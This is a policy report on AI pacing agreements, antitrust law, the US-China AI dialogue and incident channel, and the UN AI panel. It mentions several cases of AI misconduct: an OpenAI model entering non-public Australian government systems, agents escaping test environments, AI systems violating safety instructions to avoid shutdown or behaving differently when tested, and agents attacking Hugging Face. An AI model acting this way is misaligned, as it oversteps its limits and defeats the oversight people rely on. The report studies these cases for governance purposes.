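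None of the four layers gives an outsider the power to stop a release. An auditor can report that a control has failed, and the board committee can press for a repair, but the company still decides whether to release. Amodei's proposed law differs most from the accord on this point.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Legal force | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies from several countries | None | The company |
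| White House Accord (2026) | Six American companies | None | The company |
| Amodei's proposed law | Every company at or near the frontier that American law can reach | Binding | A government agency or licensed tester |

Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and all Chinese developers are missing from the accord, although Gul counts Amazon among the seven main American developers. The Seoul commitments covered a wider range of developers. The accord also does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Its signatories declared every company responsible for developing "its own technology safely", which a company can try to do while racing the others.

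### Why competition law stands in the way

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Rivals that agree to restrict what they produce can face fines of up to $100 million, their executives can go to prison, and customers can sue for three times their losses. If OpenAI and Google agreed to delay the release of better models by six months, customers would wait longer and might pay more for existing ones. A prosecutor could treat the agreement as a restriction on output, whatever the companies' motives.

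Governments have taken action against companies for agreeing to slow technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on making diesel exhaust cleaner than the law required. European law specifically prohibits agreements that limit "technical development", unless the companies can show that the benefits meet strict conditions.

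Those carmakers held back technology that protected the public, whereas a pacing agreement would be meant to hold back technology that could endanger it. American courts may not accept this distinction. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court held that companies cannot defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable, and that such arguments should be made to Congress.

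The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. Sharing a warning about a security flaw is usually safe, and so is developing a common test that each company can use as it likes. Agreeing on a release date, a cap on training compute or a waiting period is much riskier. Anthropic can impose a 14-day wait on itself, and OpenAI can independently decide to copy it. But if the two promise each other to keep it, they have made an agreement that a court could examine.

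Government encouragement would not remove the antitrust risk. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that officials had known of and tacitly approved their scheme to raise prices. Trump's praise for "self-policing" would therefore not protect the accord's six signatories if they began discussing at their regular meetings how fast each should develop AI.

A government has at least three ways to help. The most dependable is to impose the limit on each company separately by law, as Amodei proposes, because the companies then don't need an agreement with each other. American competition law protects joint petitions to the government, so the companies can campaign together for such a law.

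Congress could instead exempt a pacing agreement. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against competition claims when they make voluntary agreements under government supervision for national defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It is uncertain whether the act could cover an agreement to reduce AI development, because the government has mainly used it to increase supply.

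The quickest way for companies to reduce their antitrust risk is to obtain a letter in which the Justice Department states that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan. The letter would not bind private plaintiffs or European authorities, so it suits agreements on common testing standards better than agreements to limit the speed of AI development.

A new law would need political support that did not exist in 2026. Parekh (2026) notes in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Trump could still veto a bill, and he has resisted calls for new safety rules.

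### Coordination over broken cryptography

OpenAI, Anthropic and the American government came together within months over a narrower danger. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted officials on what to disclose and when.

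On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The bodies urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. These methods rest on different mathematics and do not share the disclosed weaknesses.

The next day, the New York Times reported that the NSA had gone further in private. Its unnamed sources said the agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) reports that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request at that point. The NSA later disputed the reports, according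 to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. The companies had restricted access to their research findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Both also brought forward their move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. They announced no pause in their research. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

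Several things made this coordination easier than an agreement to slow AI in general. Each company had its own evidence of the danger, so neither had to trust the other's account. Publishing the methods would have helped attackers, and neither company had to give up a product to keep them secret. Defenders already had a remedy. A general slowdown would affect the companies' main business, and they would have to agree to it with much less certainty about the danger.

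Secrecy made the arrangement hard for outsiders to check. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, likens the agency's role to "a secret regulatory regime". The government's public statements also seemed to conflict. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) reports that the three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, while a separate NSA notice that day described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The statements may be compatible, since a threat can be serious without being immediate, but outsiders could not inspect the findings to tell whether they were.

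The two companies also could not contain the danger for long. They had found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third developer with a strong enough model could find them too. Their restrictions gave everyone else an unknown amount of time to replace the vulnerable cryptography.

### Objections to company-led pacing

Leading companies that agree to slow down can resemble a cartel. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares Amodei's fear of a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed to slow everyone down. A limit on speed could protect Anthropic's lead and would save all the companies money on research.

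This objection is strong against a private agreement, because customers could not tell whether the companies had slowed down for safety or for profit. It is weaker against the law Amodei proposed in November. A public agency or licensed testers would decide whether a model could go ahead, and developers well behind the frontier would be exempt. The law could still favour the leaders, since a challenger would face its full costs just as it began to catch up.

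Other critics dismiss the proposals as public relations. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) compares Altman's worries to a satirical headline because he runs one of the companies responsible. The usual reply is that a company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals. That explains why a company might not stop, but not why it could not take smaller steps, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have delayed training. Reports from embedded evaluators would be better evidence of restraint than essays, provided the companies let the evaluators publish unfavourable findings.

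Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's example can improve safety elsewhere, but thinks that it also draws others into a race to superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". If he is right, all companies could adopt the best current practices and still build something they could not control. Amodei replies that careful development can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The two disagree about how hard the technical problem is, so better coordination alone would not settle the dispute.

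American agreements also do not bind Chinese developers. The Toda Peace Institute made a similar point in June, responding to an earlier essay by Amodei. It argued that governance of such large risks could not be limited to a democratic coalition. Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills to tighten export controls so that it stays ahead. But three 90-day waits would use up a nine-month lead if each delayed American progress by its full length and Chinese developers never waited.

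Models with published weights are even harder to cover. A company can keep its own researchers from using a new model for 14 or 90 days, but once it publishes the weights, any other developer can immediately use the model to build the next one. Huang, whose company sells chips to many of these developers, has opposed Amodei over open models and China throughout 2026. Amodei's law could block an American company from publishing a dangerous frontier model, but could only delay the free release of an equally capable model from a country without the same rule.

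## The dialogue and incident channel between the United States and China

The White House Accord and the American proposals for pacing leave out Chinese developers, so an arrangement covering both countries needs the involvement of their governments. By early December 2026, Washington and Beijing had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not agreed to limit what anyone may build.

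### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement and held no second round. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the United States sent security officials and diplomats to manage specific risks, while China saw AI talks as one way to steady the wider relationship, much as climate talks had been.

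In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covered only that decision and included no way to check compliance, but both governments published it.

Talks resumed after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the Chinese foreign ministry had confirmed the two presidents' agreement to hold a dialogue between their governments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, such as criminal groups. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, suggested a wider agenda when he spoke of checking the brakes before setting off.

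The first session took place in September, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Economic officials were therefore in charge of the subject, and Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the preparations for Xi's visit. The American side proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of significant AI incidents.

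During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and an incident channel, a direct line for warnings. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating.

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November during a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen, their third meeting that year. The next session of the AI dialogue was due that month, but it is unclear whether it took place. Two days before the presidents met, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Officials may have held the session as part of the summit, since Bessent had said the Shenzhen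 meeting would advance the dialogue. Neither government is known to have named participants or published results from a separate session.

### Two versions of the September agreement

The White House announced the agreement late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese State Council |
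|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Meaning of "incident" | Undefined | Undefined |

The White House also announced that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Whether or not Xi agreed, the Chinese version did not use the term, and the foreign ministry was still using "AI" on 28 September.

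The difference is probably harmless, but it would matter if an official later used the American term in its older sense. There would be no incidents involving superintelligence in that sense to report yet, whereas a channel for AI incidents could already have been in frequent use in 2026.

Both versions describe political understandings, which impose no duty to stop a dangerous project and no penalty for staying silent. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh among the eight results. Below the list is a related promise that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

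### Testing practices and human control

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, speaking in New York on 10 November, expected the two countries to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. China's published summary listed neither subject, so these were American expectations rather than an agreed agenda.

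An exchange of testing practices would be useful even if neither country revealed its models. Testers in both countries need to know, for example, how to tell whether a model behaves well only because it has recognised a test. They could share the method but keep the questions secret. Keeping them secret would also stop developers from training models to pass. Tests of whether a model will help with biological weapons or hacking are harder to share, because a good test can teach someone how to get that help. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited, non-sensitive technical information.

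After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had also agreed that people should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries the Reuters report of the interview.

Only the American side is known to have described this agreement. It is compatible with what Xi said at the White House in September, that AI development should remain "always under human control", but he was speaking about AI in general and did not mention military operations. In 2024, both governments published the statement on nuclear weapons, so anyone could compare their wording. Without a Chinese text, Bessent's account is good evidence that the presidents discussed the subject but weaker evidence that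 Beijing accepted a particular rule.

His wording also doesn't specify which military decisions must involve a person, or how much involvement is enough. If the rule covers every military decision, a ship's gun could not fire automatically at an incoming missile. A rule limited to major actions would allow the gun to fire but might forbid an AI system from launching a bombing campaign. "Involved" could mean that an officer examined the evidence for each target, or that the officer had ten seconds to approve a list. An officer who always follows the machine's recommendation satisfies the rule but provides little protection.

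Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, consider a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic and want the United States and China to find red lines that both can accept. A president could keep the final decision to launch while relying on an AI system to judge whether an attack was under way. Human control would then prevent a mistaken launch only if the president had time and reason to doubt a false warning.

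### How an incident channel would have to work

In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records. As an American ally, Australia had little reason to suspect an attack. If the model had entered a Chinese ministry's computers instead, officials in Beijing might reasonably have suspected American spying.

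A warning could correct that mistake, but OpenAI would first have to notice what its model had done and tell the American government. American officials would then have to decide that the intrusion was serious enough to report, and someone with authority would have to send a message with enough detail for China to check. Chinese officials would have to receive it, pass it to the people defending the network and delay any retaliation while they investigated.

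| Step | What the governments need to settle | What they had made public by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Who looks for incidents, and how soon companies must tell their government | Nothing |
| Threshold | Which incidents require a warning | "Serious" incidents, with no definition |
| Sending | Which office sends the warning, at any hour | One government warns the other; no office named |
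| Disclosure | What the warning must contain | Nothing specific |
| Response | Who replies, how fast, and what the receiver refrains from doing meanwhile | Nothing |

The two governments may have settled some of these points in private. Before the September summit, Bessent said officials would discuss communication protocols in Shenzhen, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026).

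Setting the threshold for reporting an incident is probably the most difficult step. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American proposal covered incidents that count as threats to national security. That would include an AI agent attacking a power grid, but perhaps not an agent that escaped from a test and did nothing harmful, although the escape could be the better warning of future threats. A lower threshold would cover the escape but would also bring more false alarms and require more disclosure. Reporting that an unreleased model has escaped its test environment would reveal to a rival that the model exists and roughly what it can do.

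A workable warning might therefore focus on what the receiver needs to defend itself. The sender could give the times of the intrusion, the internet addresses that the agent used and a way to block it, without revealing how the developer trained the model. Chinese defenders could check these details against their own records, so they would not have to rely entirely on the American explanation.

A warning is more reassuring when the recipient expects the sender to be honest. Suppose that Chinese officials find an American AI agent in a government network and consider an accident and an attack equally likely. They expect Washington to report 90% of accidents and to pass off 30% of its attacks as accidents. If Washington then tells them that this was an accident, they should raise the probability of an accident from 50% to 75%. If they expect Washington to disguise only 5% of its attacks this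 way, they should raise it to about 95%.

A channel also makes silence informative. On the same assumptions, the probability of an accident falls from 50% to about 10% if no warning arrives. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the danger of opening a channel before companies can reliably detect and report incidents. If a developer failed to notice that its agent had escaped, or its lawyers spent a week considering what to disclose, the other government could take the silence as evidence that the incident was deliberate. It would not have drawn that conclusion without a channel, because it would not have expected a warning.

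Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for when to send a notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could still mistake a technical failure for an attack.

Governments also have reasons to delay reporting bad news. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for more than two days, until a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the radiation. Other countries may have no way to detect an AI incident. A country that expects sanctions or ridicule after every warning will tend to wait until someone else finds out, so how the other country responds to one warning affects whether it gets the next.

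### The Moscow–Washington hotline

Some people have compared the new channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, which was actually a teleprinter link. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, an important letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in full. The American and Soviet governments signed an agreement in June 1963 to create a direct link, which opened that August. They chose text over speech to allow time for translation and thought.

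The hotline proved useful in the Six-Day War of 1967, when Moscow and Washington exchanged about twenty messages. After Israeli forces mistakenly attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to explain why American aircraft were flying towards the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought that the United States was joining the war. An incident channel has a similar purpose, which is to let one side explain a visible and alarming event before the other misreads it.

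The US-Soviet hotline did not stop either country from doing what it had decided to do. President Carter used it in December 1979 to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for help. The hotline played no part in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system mistakenly reported incoming American missiles and a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Nobody can establish whether the hotline prevented a war, because nobody knows what would have happened without it.

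A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer model for AI than their 1963 hotline. The two countries promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon, and of unidentified objects on their missile-warning systems if these created a risk of nuclear war. Leaders could use the hotline for whatever they considered urgent, but officials watching radar screens needed to know which events to report. Engineers who find an AI agent outside its test environment need similar guidance.

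AI makes some of the later steps harder. An American president in 1967 knew where the fleet was and could order it to turn round. In an AI incident, the government may depend on a private company to learn what happened, and copies of an agent that have spread to other people's computers may be impossible to recall. The response may also have to come within minutes, which favours a direct link between technical teams over one between presidents.

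China's record with hotlines is a further reason to agree on procedures in advance. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In both cases the two governments had a way to communicate, but Chinese leaders did not want to use it or had not decided what to say. A rule that a duty officer must acknowledge every message within an hour, without having to comment on it, would at least confirm that a warning had been received before leaders decided how to respond.

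### A pact without trust

Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each country is confident enough that the other is also restrained. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets standards against money laundering. She does not expect the two countries to trust each other or to agree soon on privacy, censorship or military uses. She would begin with shared dangers, because neither country would benefit if an AI system copied itself beyond anyone's control or helped someone make a biological weapon.

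Her proposal has three parts. The two countries would first agree on early signs of danger, such as AI doing much more AI research by itself, systems becoming better at manipulating their tests, or a sudden rise in a developer's chip use. They would then agree on which work must slow or pause when these signs show that capabilities are advancing faster than safeguards. Finally, they would make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that compliance served each country's interests.

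Inspections and penalties can make a pact worthwhile even if the other side might lie. Suppose that secretly continuing a project is worth 2 points more to a country than complying, and that inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it. A penalty of more than 4 points would make cheating worse than complying on average, even for a government that didn't care about keeping its promise. If the chance of being caught were only 10%, the penalty would have to exceed 20 points.

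The agreement of September 2026 is far from meeting these conditions. A shared set of tests could help the countries recognise the danger signs, so Bessent's proposed exchange would be a start on Wagman's first part. But some of these signs are visible only inside companies. OpenAI has published estimates of how much research its agents can do, but another developer could keep such figures secret. The countries would also have to decide when safeguards had fallen behind, and researchers in the same company disagree about this.

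Wagman considers an agreement to slow down if certain danger signs appear more realistic than a permanent limit on the speed of AI development. Governments can accept such an agreement without first agreeing that AI is moving too fast, and a leader who thinks the signs will never appear expects to give up nothing by signing. The agreement would be harder to keep if the signs did appear when one country was close to a breakthrough.

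### Who gains from talking

Critics suspect that talks mainly give more time to the side that is behind. *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, judged after the May summit that Xi's approach appeared intended to extend the trade truce and gain "more time and strategic space" for China. Beijing wanted to prevent new tariffs and export controls. The judgement was about the whole relationship, but AI talks could also give China time if American officials postponed restrictions to keep the talks going.

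What the United States did in November counts against this objection. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those it rents abroad, and the presidents still met. The dialogue also doesn't ask either country's developers to slow down, so it cannot by itself help the country that is behind catch up. The objection would be much stronger if the United States relaxed its controls or delayed American models in return for further talks.

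According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators were also suspicious, claiming that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared losing its lead. They expected it to tighten controls regardless, which it did. In the debate over slowing AI development, each side has accused Amodei of helping the other. Trump called fears of existential danger a "sick conspiracy" to benefit China, while Chinese state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to benefit the United States.

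Talks can also be a source of intelligence. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) cites former American officials who said that Washington would gain insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can learn about American weaknesses in the same way. Both governments therefore have reason to keep attending but also to say little of substance, and delegations that come mainly to listen will not readily report their own accidents.

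### What Trump and Xi want from global rules

Neither president wants the bilateral dialogue to become a world regulator, though their reasons differ. Trump said before the September summit that he wanted to leave the subject "exactly where it is", and was reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected any "globalist scheme of control" over the technology. On this view, the incident channel is acceptable because it leaves each government free to decide what its own developers may do.

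Xi's government supports global rules in principle and wants the United Nations to be the main place for making them. When a journalist asked on 28 September whether the dialogue with Washington was a sufficient framework for global governance, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called for upholding the UN's role as the main channel. He presented talks with the United States as a way to work towards AI that benefits everyone, according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

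Another spokesperson, Mao Ning, responded on 16 November to an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Yicai reported that she called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to ideological lines and closed circles. This position also serves China's interests. China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July, and it can expect more support in a body where every state has a voice than in a group of American allies. China's support for the UN does not show that it would accept foreign inspectors in its data centres.

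Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting in mid-December, at the Miami summit of the G20 group of large economies. Trade is likely to take up much of their time, because they have yet to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The United States, which is hosting the summit, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any new commitment on AI in Miami is more likely to come from the two presidents' meeting than from the G20.

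## What the United Nations has set up and what its powers allow

Every country with a competing AI project belongs to the United Nations, and China wants it to be the main place for making rules about AI. In 2025, UN members created a scientific panel and a yearly discussion on AI, but neither can give orders to states or companies. Some older UN organs have greater powers under the Charter, the UN's 1945 founding treaty. The Security Council can order a government to stop a project, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The International Court of Justice can also order a state to stop one, but only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction.

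### How the Panel and the Dialogue came about

In October 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres asked 39 experts how the world should govern AI. In their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), they examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries took part in none of them. They recommended a regular policy dialogue and a scientific panel that would give all governments the same evidence. They thought an institution with powers to monitor and enforce might become necessary later, but did not propose one.

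Days later, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement that committed them to creating both bodies. Settling the terms took another 11 months. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI dates its founding to 26 August 2025, when the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote.

Governments had disagreed about how independent the Panel should be. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). Developing countries wanted governments to give the Panel some guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed working rules, so they settled for a vague text.

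| | The Panel | The Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Summarise existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects | Discuss AI governance and share experience |
| Who takes part | 40 experts, in a personal capacity | All 193 member states, with companies, researchers and civil society |
| Output | A yearly report and shorter briefs | A summary by the co-chairs and, in 2027, "common understandings" |
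| Power to bind anyone | None | None |
| Duration | Members' terms end in February 2029 | Sessions in July 2026 and May 2027 |
| Military AI | Outside the mandate | Outside the mandate |

Guterres chose the 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They come from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany and one from each of the others. The members elected two co-chairs, the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

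When the General Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026, the United States objected that the UN was exceeding its mandate and asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2. United Nations records show that only Paraguay voted with the United States, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favor, as did China and Russia, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

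The resolution confines both bodies to "the non-military domain", so the Panel left out autonomous weapons and military uses of chemical and biological technology. This leaves a large gap in any study of competing states. If a company trains a model that can break into computer networks, the Panel can assess how criminals might use it but not how an army might. Governments discuss autonomous weapons separately, in talks that began in Geneva in 2014.

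### What the Panel found

The United Nations' panel first met in March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* on 1 July. The report concludes that AI capabilities are improving quickly, and in some areas faster than before. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

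The Panel also used METR's measure of the longest software task that AI can complete, based on how long the task would take a human expert. That length doubled every 6.6 months before October 2024 (about 3.5-fold growth a year) and has doubled every 4.6 months since then (about sixfold a year). The Panel added that AI was still unreliable and had trouble with complex, multi-step projects. The Panel's data end in May 2026.

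On loss of control, the Panel found "no scientific guarantees" that AI agents will obey instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, so tests may not show how they would behave in ordinary use. The Panel judged that current oversight cannot adequately manage these risks. It warned that the gap between capabilities and safeguards "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but did not estimate how likely they are.

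The Panel thinks that using AI to build AI adds to the danger. AI reportedly writes 75% of developers' new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up progress further, which would make AI harder to control. The Panel's warning about agents soon had an example outside the laboratory, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the same month the Panel published.

Competition gets much less attention. The Panel wrote that rapid international action on shared standards could avoid the "race to the bottom" that comes from pure competition between companies and countries. It cited no study for this claim and examined no case in which rivalry made a developer less careful.

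Its evidence on concentration is much more complete. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. Private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025. They also decide for themselves which risks are serious enough to justify withholding a model, and no outsider verifies those decisions.

### How sure the Panel is

The report represents "a broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. At the United Nations briefing for its launch, Ressa called the findings "the minimum we all agree on". She said that 40 people from different countries do not move towards the most alarming claim, because the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. This consensus makes the warning about control more credible than if a few worried members had written it, but it also hides how much more or less worried individual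 members are.

The Panel's task includes recording scientific disagreement, but the report does not name any question on which its own members disagreed. It mostly describes disagreement among other researchers, such as economists whose forecasts of AI's effects differ at least tenfold. At the briefing, Bengio said that some researchers expect exponential progress to continue while others think AI has reached a plateau, though he saw no evidence of a plateau. Some people in the industry think recursive self-improvement could be 18 months to two years away, but Bengio said he was agnostic about that.

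The Panel listed seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, productivity and the extent to which AI helps non-state groups make biological weapons. Loss of control is not on the list, although elsewhere the Panel calls keeping agents controllable an unsolved problem. Unlike the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, the Panel did not grade its confidence in each finding. A government can therefore learn from the report that loss of control is a serious possibility, but not whether the Panel thinks it is more or less likely than, for example, a pandemic that someone creates with AI's help.

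According to Ressa, the members wrote the report in about a month and a half. It shows signs of haste, such as giving both 1940 and 1945 as the base year for the same statistic about new jobs. Such slips do not affect the findings on control, but they are a reason to treat the report's account of the evidence as preliminary.

### What the first Dialogue produced

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 member states had a seat, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The meeting produced no treaty or commitments. Its main result was an 18-page summary, which the co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, released on 8 September.

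UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four points on which the co-chairs saw views converging:

1. AI has great promise for development, but governments must weigh it against the risks.
2. Countries differ widely in computing power, data and skills, and closing these gaps needs investment and cooperation.
3. Governments and developers must respect human rights throughout AI's life cycle, and protect children in particular.
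4. No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these four points would require a developer to do anything before training or releasing a dangerous model. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) had proposed six outcomes in January, including a framework for evaluating frontier AI, but the four points do not include such a framework.

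In the consultations before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Similarly, three legal scholars who read the national statements found very little about a forum that could keep AI from becoming a danger to peace or security, as they report in EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). Participants also disagreed about human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay based their positions on human rights law, while the joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights.

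The scholars think access to AI is the subject on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. Such commitments could also matter for pacing AI development, because a country with no frontier developer may see little benefit in slowing other countries' developers unless it gets computing power or access to models in return.

The United States sent a White House science adviser, Katie Strickland, to the meeting, where she spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. The European Union's representative warned of a race to the bottom.

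The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have a harder task than their predecessors. They must get governments to agree on "common understandings" about AI governance priorities, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The results will go into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The General Assembly has not yet authorised a third session, so governments that dislike the Dialogue could let it lapse.

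### What Washington and Beijing want from the UN

American hostility to UN work on AI is recent. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which called for safe and trustworthy systems and passed by consensus. That July, it co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity.

But at a Security Council debate the day before the Dialogue's ceremonial launch in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. In New Delhi the following February he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI", as reported in AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He offered other countries American technology instead, which the White House's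 *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents as the way to "real AI sovereignty".

The United States opposes global AI standards partly because rivals such as China and Russia could shape them. According to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), a State Department official still saw value in coordinating on actual harms. That might include sharing reports of AI incidents, but it would not include a UN limit on training.

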